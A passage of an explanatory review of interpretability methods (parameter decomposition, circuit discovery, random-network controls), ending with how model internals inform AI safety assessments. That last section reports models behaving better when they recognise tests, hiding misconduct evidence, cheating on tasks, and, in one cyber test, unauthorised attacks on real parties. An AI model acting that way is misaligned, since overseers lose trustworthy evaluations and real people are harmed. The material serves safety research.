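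*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced the gradient estimates, which made the first method compute-intensive and sensitive to its settings. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains another network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. A piece with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The method draws strengths at random from the permitted range and penalises any change in the output.

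That paper defines components that meet all the conditions as the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the 2026 successor, call them only "strong candidates". Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of permitted strengths that changes the output most. An extra component holds whatever part of the original weights the other components miss. Like an error node, it shows nothing about the mechanism, so the method penalises its size.

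### Why the pieces must survive ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the ablation test with a deliberately useless decomposition. For every training input x, they imagine a component θ_x that produces the original model's output on x when all other weights are zero. They mark θ_x as important only for x, and add one more component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others. The components then sum exactly to the original weights, and θ_x alone reproduces the output on x. But they form a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the model, and they would not generalise to a new input.

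The lookup table fails when other components are partly active. On input x, the method may switch on the components for other inputs in any combination, and these will usually change the output. If the pieces S₁ explain the model's behaviour on x₁ and the pieces S₂ explain it on x₂, the requirement implies that the two sets together still work on both:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

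Mechanistic faithfulness can be defined as a requirement on the weights. Explanations of single inputs can then combine into an explanation of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues instead call a replacement model mechanistically faithful when perturbing it has the same effects as perturbing the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each position in the text. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces switched on and the extra component left out. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

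| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition was less robust under the worst-case search. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is zero for identical probabilities), was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit faint interference from circuits that play no real part in a prediction. They suggest testing decompositions against the ablations that researchers would actually perform, and say they don't know how much robustness is enough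 to combine explanations.

The number of pieces the decomposition uses appears to depend more on the model than on the analyst's settings. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 whether Bushnaq and colleagues allowed half as many pieces as in the main experiment or four times as many. Transcoders used more features whenever more were available. With each method's standard training, the decomposition predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives.

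They also tested their understanding of one piece by editing it. The piece was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects, and they chose this case because few pieces seemed to be involved. The edit still supports their account of this piece, because they changed the model's own weights and had predicted the effect.

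The method remains limited to small models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the largest demonstrations used models with about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than the Gemma 2 models for which open sets of learned features exist. A list of important pieces also doesn't explain how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues connect their pieces with gradient-based attributions, but stress that the resulting graphs are not enough to calculate the output, whereas a full account of the computation would be.

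One of these graphs concerns the text "< u , v", after which the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Fourteen pieces were enough when the graph only had to reproduce this prediction with the other pieces switched off. The prediction failed completely when the other pieces were instead set to the most damaging strengths a search could find, and the graph that passed this test was far more complex. The small graph still identified parts that matter. Removing one of its pieces from the original model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

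## Circuit discovery: several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers use circuit discovery to look for a small part of a model that can produce a behaviour by itself. They switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The method doesn't require contributions that add up to a total, so it avoids the arbitrary divisions of an additive identity. But the score depends on what replaces the parts they switch off, and circuits with almost nothing in common can all get a perfect score.

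### Finding and scoring a circuit

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small handles the name task, in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to supply "Mary". The intact model scores "Mary" above "John" on 99.3% of such prompts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one attention head sends along a chosen route with the signal it sends on another prompt. This identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on.

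The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to shift the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-movers copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for such a circuit: it should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include every head that takes part (circuit completeness), and include no irrelevant ones (minimality). Their circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest versions of these tests.

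The usual score compares margins, where the margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

score(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(M) is the margin of the intact model, m(C) is the margin with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the margin with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same margin as the whole model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without m(∅), and their circuit scored 87%.

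### The ablation value as a baseline

To ablate a head, a researcher must replace its output with some other value. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because it is arbitrary and later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output. They used the head's mean output over similar prompts with three unrelated names. The mean keeps information that is the same in all these prompts, such as that a name comes next, and removes information that varies, such as which name. A third option, resampling, uses the head's output on a single other prompt.

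Suppose the intact model's margin is 4, with the circuit contributing 3 and one head outside it contributing 1. That head contributes 0.8 on average over the reference prompts and −0.5 on one of them.

| Value given to the outside head | Margin | Share of the intact margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | 75% |
| Mean | 3.8 | 95% |
| Resampled | 2.5 | 63% |

The circuit is the same in every row. The ablation value acts as a baseline, like the black image in Integrated Gradients or the reference group in a wage decomposition.

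In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much such choices change the name circuit's score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Scores rose when they instead ablated single connections between components. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

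The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's margin by the model's. If the circuit's margins on two prompts are 3 and 1 and the model's are 4 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the ratios is 138%. Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few were tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the intact model's margin is close to zero.

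Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were not in doubt. One program reports what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection in its model carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so a circuit without the connection still works. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it.

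Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three discovery methods recovered it imperfectly. Those methods all used or approximated resampling, and Miller and colleagues found that the methods recovered the resampling circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit for the name task must include whatever determines that a name comes next, but under mean ablation it need not.

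The MIB benchmark fixes the choice of replacement values by convention, taking them all from a set counterfactual prompt paired with each prompt. It scores circuits of ten sizes, and its main measure is the average distance between a circuit's score and 1. For the name task in GPT-2, circuits found by one discovery method had a distance of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual values, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used values optimised to do little harm. Random circuits had a distance of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do best, because the search then used the same kind of ablation as the test.

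The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. On this model, the same method identified the circuit's connections slightly better with means (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with counterfactual values (0.73). This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the ablation with the best score may not recover the true circuit best.

Measuring each connection exactly did not guarantee a good circuit either. For the name task in Qwen-2.5, exact measurement had a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for a method that estimates the effects with integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they had to use fewer examples with the exact method, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition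 on the benchmark improved results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

Even when researchers agree on an ablation value, several circuits can have the same score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. The network therefore computes Y = X by two routes, each sufficient alone.

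There are four possible circuits: the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Researchers test each by setting the nodes outside it to 0. With {A}, node B is 0 and the output equals A, which equals X. With {B}, node A is 0 and the output equals B, which also equals X. With {A, B}, nothing changes. All three therefore reproduce the full model's output exactly. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

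Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network. It also leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that applies the same criteria to both nodes must rank {A} and {B} equally.

Changing one node at a time settles the question. The table shows the network's output and the output each circuit predicts, assuming that changes to nodes outside a circuit don't affect its prediction.

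| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. Changing the ablation value would also have been enough to rule out {A} and {B}. If researchers set outside nodes to 1 instead of 0, both circuits always output 1, which is wrong when X is 0. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but finding them in a large model, where a second route may be active only on some inputs, is an open problem, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges.

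### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

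They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each of these, they listed every labelling of its neurons as logic gates (such as AND or OR) that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

They also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. The standard test for this is an interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks a language model adds numbers by carrying the one. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry signal with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. When all such interventions have the same effect on the algorithm and on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. When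 Mueller and colleagues tested the carry hypothesis in Llama 3.1 with a method that learns where to intervene, the model gave the predicted answer at most 65% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed the test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 places.

Some of the rival labellings are more alike than the totals suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of a single circuit. The first two agree on every hidden neuron and differ only at the output. If a and b are the neurons that feed the output, one labelling calls it "not a" and the other "b and not a". These gates disagree only when a and b are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. Setting both neurons to 0 directly could distinguish the two labellings. But the 159 placements had already passed tests by intervention,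 so differences that no input reveals do not account for all the competing explanations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because less of the network was unused.

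Whether it matters that several circuits can explain one behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues see a reasonable case for not requiring uniqueness, because an explanation that lets people predict and control behaviour is not undermined by a rival that does so equally well. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. But Méloux and colleagues show that current criteria are not enough for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once. They studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should show why it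 would.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2 and then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. Both circuits produced the right name on every prompt when all other connections were set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Across 20 such circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every one.

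Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model and are active in normal operation, unlike the backups involved in self-repair. Their results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism at work in the intact model, the model should have kept most of its accuracy, unless the few shared connections are crucial. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is disabled, but this does not show that the intact model uses it.

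The smallest circuit they found illustrates the difference. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. Alone, the circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The head appears to be one that Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name-mover, a head that lowers the score of whatever name it attends to.

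In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about which word to attend to, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. That would be enough to get the answer right without any of the original circuit's mechanisms. In the intact model, the other heads direct this one towards "Mary", so it lowers the score of the right answer. If this reading is correct, the small circuit passes the test by a method that the model does not use.

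Testing the three connections one at a time would have been misleading as well. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

The number of rival circuits also depends on how strict the test is. Using another discovery method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name from two, a lenient standard, with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair under the lenient standard shared 6% of their combined connections, compared with 34% under the strict one. Chen and colleagues regard the greater agreement as a by-product of the stricter objective. But we would also expect it from the two-pathway example, because fewer explanations can pass a stricter test.

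Different circuits can also be different descriptions of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest that the models process rare tokens differently.

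They tested each circuit on the tokens used to find the others. Connections found only in one group's circuit also helped on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms. They did not examine single features or token positions, so they cannot rule out specialisation at those levels.

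Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut hides these differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only those the method selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Testing a circuit on inputs other than those that produced it is therefore more informative than comparing diagrams. In all three models it examined, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found pairs of variants of the name task for which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. Overlap can also mislead in the opposite direction. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their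 task.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to run the whole method on a network that has no mechanism to find, such as one with random weights. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for the thousands of comparisons involved, reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. A random network can serve the same purpose as the salmon, and as the HUMBUG data did for growth accounting.

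*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects several such results. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and found that saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter to the classifier, could still look plausible. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers and got features that seemed interpretable. The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

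The paper proposes a formal test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to N randomised copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (N + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a few are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. For the location of places, a linear fit to the raw token encodings of a small Pythia model already explained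 about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

The probes may still have found real information despite these results. A random network still receives real text, and much of the information about parts of speech is in the encoding of each word and survives random layers. The control separates what training added from what was already in the input. The features of the sparse autoencoders could likewise reflect regularities in the text, which would make them genuine but not evidence of a learned mechanism.

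*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* disputes the view that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. It argues that most of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical controls under other names. It also calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar". A trained network with two sufficient pathways would pass easily, but the test would not show whether the network used {A}, {B} or both.

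### When a causal abstraction names the wrong cause

Interchange interventions eliminate many false explanations, but an explanation can pass all of them and still identify the wrong cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an internal node and copies that node to the output. It also copies X₂ to another node, which is not connected to the output, so only X₁ affects the output. Now suppose the two inputs are always equal in the data, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

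A researcher proposes a simpler algorithm that reads an input, stores it and outputs it. The researcher matches the stored value to the node that holds X₁ and the output to the network's output, but matches the input to X₂. With no intervention, the algorithm and the network agree because X₂ equals X₁. If the researcher sets the stored value to 0 or 1, both output that value. The algorithm passes every test and is a valid causal abstraction, yet it wrongly attributes the output to X₂. The error appears only on a new input such as (1, 0), where the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

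The explanation is already wrong about how the network handles (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though its predictions for those inputs are right, so the problem is more than a failure to generalise. A failure to generalise would be unsurprising by itself, because for any explanation and any finite set of inputs, someone can construct a network that fits the explanation on those inputs and departs from it on another. Every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, and causal abstraction does not guarantee generalisation without them.

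Another reply is that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds, in this case that X₁ equals X₂. Models learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and break on contrived ones, so explanations limited to typical inputs are worth having. Stating the condition makes the predictions safe to use when it holds, but X₂ remains in the explanation as the source of the output.

Changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed would expose the mistake, but this requires running the network on inputs that never occur in the data. Marginal SHAP values are computed using such inputs and conditional ones are not, which is why the two disagree when a model ignores x₂ but x₂ always equals x₁. In a language model, it is hard to notice which features of the input always vary together. For instance, every prompt in the name task mentions the giver twice and the recipient once, so a head that responds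 to how often a name occurs would behave the same on all of them as one that responds to who is giving.

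## Evidence from model internals in safety assessments

Most safety tests give a model an opportunity to do harm in a scenario that shows signs of being artificial. A model that behaves well may be responding to the opportunity or to those signs, which would be absent from a real opportunity. Since 2025 Anthropic has looked inside its models for evidence of which one they are responding to, and has published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

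### Finding signs of test awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes the most detailed study and uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that a scenario is a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, use a similar term loosely for what a model's responses suggest, and do not mean to imply that models are like people.

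During training, Sonnet 4.5's responses described scenarios as tests increasingly often. Models rarely take harmful actions in such responses, so test results may look better than behaviour in real use. Excluding these responses from scoring solves the problem only if a model always mentions a test when it recognises one. Anthropic therefore asked whether recognising a test without mentioning it also affected behaviour, and how the model would behave without that recognition.

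The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model's middle layer. They used it to compare the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and a chance to misbehave, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had the largest increase in average activity. The researchers measured this activity on the prompts alone, so the increase could not come from the model's own remarks about tests. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and "Rationalism and AI safety" also ranked among the ten largest increases on at least one misalignment test.

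They interpreted each feature from the texts that activate it most and from the tokens it directly promotes, which they identified by applying direct logit attribution to the feature. These interpretations are uncertain. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and many honeypots are stories about falsified records or hidden payments, so the feature might respond to fraud within the story rather than to signs that the story is invented. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in brain imaging, called reverse inference, in which researchers infer a mental process from activity in a brain system that serves several such processes.

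Anthropic also compared the models' logits with a technique called logit diff amplification:

amplified logit = final logit + α × (final logit − earlier logit).

With α = −1 this gives the earlier model, and with α = 0 the final model. Setting α = 1 doubles the change between them, so if a token's logit rose from 1 to 3, the amplified logit is 5. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, amplification made responses identify the honeypots as tests more often, and often sooner. Amplification helps reveal rare behaviour but does not locate the mechanism behind it.

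### Suppressing the suspected directions

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, the researchers chose fourteen directions in the model's activations. Ten were autoencoder features. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token, and repeated the tests.

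| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions | Highest rate with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of the suppressions increased misaligned actions, mostly to between 1% and 5%. In one scenario, the model could delete files showing its own misconduct before a compliance scan. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

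The normal response did not mention a test, so this case suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior even when the model does not mention it. But the altered response also contained no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when the unmodified model misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

Any strong disturbance might cause misbehaviour, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the fourteen they had selected. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. The control is useful but small. If the selected and random features were interchangeable, the largest of the 24 effects would still come from a selected feature 58% of the time, so the peak of 8–9% is weak evidence by itself.

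The number of chosen directions that had an effect is more informative. If five of the 24 directions raised the rate, for example, all five would be among the chosen ones by chance only 4.7% of the time. Even this calculation is too favourable, because several chosen directions represent similar ideas and probably have similar effects. The researchers also tuned the intervention's strength to maximise visible effects without making the output incoherent, and did not match the strength of the four prompt-based directions to that of the controls.

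Comparing a chosen direction with random ones cannot rule out that it mixes test recognition with something else, such as attention to ethics. If it does, suppressing the direction would cause misbehaviour even if recognising a test had no effect on behaviour. Anthropic considers such mixing unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' top examples refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is stronger for the prompt pairs than for a feature that promotes the word "fraud".

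The researchers repeated the experiment in 50 longer scenarios, in which another AI model played the other parts and flagged concerning behaviour. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or the direction that distinguishes fictional from real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour by much more than suppressing random features did. In one scenario, the model trained a system on user data labelled "Do Not Use" after noting that this broke the rules. The concerning behaviour mostly consisted of complying with harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios, and the model did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

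Across these experiments, concerning behaviour tended to be more common where the model mentioned tests less often. An internal representation might both cause these remarks and restrain the model, or writing the remarks might restrain the model. The experiments did not separate these explanations. If the second is correct, recognising a test without mentioning it would matter much less.

### From the altered model to the ordinary one

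Suppressing a direction shows what can happen when researchers push the model away from its normal activations. To test whether the features matter in ordinary runs, Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. It used the earlier version of the model because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few other responses were left to compare. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. They did worse when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone.

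A feature can predict misbehaviour weakly and still have a large effect on it. If the feature is equally active on every honeypot, it could restrain the model on all of them without predicting on which ones the model misbehaves. Weakly predictive features may also have no effect, if they merely accompany whatever restrains the model. Anthropic's inference therefore rests on the identification assumption that the suppressed directions carry test recognition in ordinary runs and affect misbehaviour only through it. The researchers write that they do not yet understand the mechanism, and suggest studying it with circuit-finding methods, which include attribution graphs.

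They conclude that, on certain tests, awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. On the honeypots, the rate of misaligned actions fell from about 11% for Sonnet 4 to 0% for Sonnet 4.5. A reader who looked at the effect of suppressing the most effective direction could attribute 9 of the 11 points to awareness and 2 to other changes. With a direction that has no effect, the split would be 0 and 11. Both splits add up exactly, and neither is an upper limit on the role of awareness, since suppressing one direction may leave much of that awareness intact.

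Anthropic also stresses that the altered model never behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. On the honeypots, this is weak evidence of improvement, because 9 misaligned responses in 100 are statistically indistinguishable from 11. The sabotage test is much better evidence that training also improved the model in other ways, because the rates were a few percent against more than 40%. The experiments on the earlier version also support this, because suppressing the same directions increased misaligned actions more in that version than in the later one.

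Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with the safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 standard mainly because of the model's performance on capability tests, and this study did not determine that choice. The study contributed to a separate alignment assessment, which judged Sonnet 4.5 "very likely" to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It also contributed to a recommendation for more realistic tests.

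### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Later results were similar. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing directions for test awareness and sensitivity to monitoring made the model more willing to assist misuse. The suppression had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the model still showed less misaligned behaviour than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Internal tools detected signs of test awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, and the summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. That is true only if the tools miss few cases, because every case they miss is counted in the 71%.

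In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this distinction had so far affected behaviour only modestly. The two findings require separate evidence. Activations may differ between tests and real use because the texts differ, even if nothing later in the model uses the difference.

The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge then assigns the score. A score of 6 means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a definite choice by the model.

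This definition describes a causal connection, but the judge scores what the tools show, so the percentage does not measure how behaviour would change without the awareness. cheema objects that the card contains little or no estimate of the direction or size of this change. The figure could be 43% whether awareness altered only the wording of those responses, in which case the audit's conclusions would stand, or prevented harm in all of them, in which case the audit would greatly understate the risk.

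In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a small experiment that changed the prompt instead of the activations. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

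The only change was the added line, so the fall measures the line's effect on that task. To apply it to the 43% of transcripts, we would have to assume that recognising a test unaided has the same effect as being told about one. peralice calls the results very tentative and tried only this one change to the prompt.

### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows how far Mythos 5.2's behaviour depends on recognising tests, so researchers cannot check an explanation of that behaviour against the truth. They can, however, check their tools on a model they have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, with a benchmark in which AI agents must investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish.

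Some of the agents could use a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. The task is harder without that data, which may reveal what someone trained into the model.

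Training rewards the two language models only for accurate reconstruction, so a description could help rebuild an activation while misrepresenting what the model uses it for. Similarly, a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs through a different computation. The benchmark adds a check beyond reconstruction because the researchers created the flaw and know the correct answer. Success on it shows that the descriptions help an investigator find the flaw, but not that each description is true.

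Applying the result to an ordinary model requires assuming that natural flaws leave traces like those of deliberate ones. A deliberate flaw may be easier to find if training concentrated it in a few strong features, or harder if the developers trained the model to conceal it. Estimating the rate of false alarms would also require auditing models without the flaw.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. They had no known answer to compare against, so they checked their findings with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. When methods agree, the finding is less likely to result from an error in just one of them, but methods that read the same activations can share an error.

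### The cost of each mistake

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such findings are used in a decision. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on four arguments, which draw on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misalignment through adversarial training, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Undetected awareness could weaken both the alignment assessment and the argument from earlier models, because those models may also have behaved better in tests than in use.

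No published formula turns these arguments into a risk rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He also tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. In September, Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not a finding from inside the models.

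One such incident shows the harm that false reassurance can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

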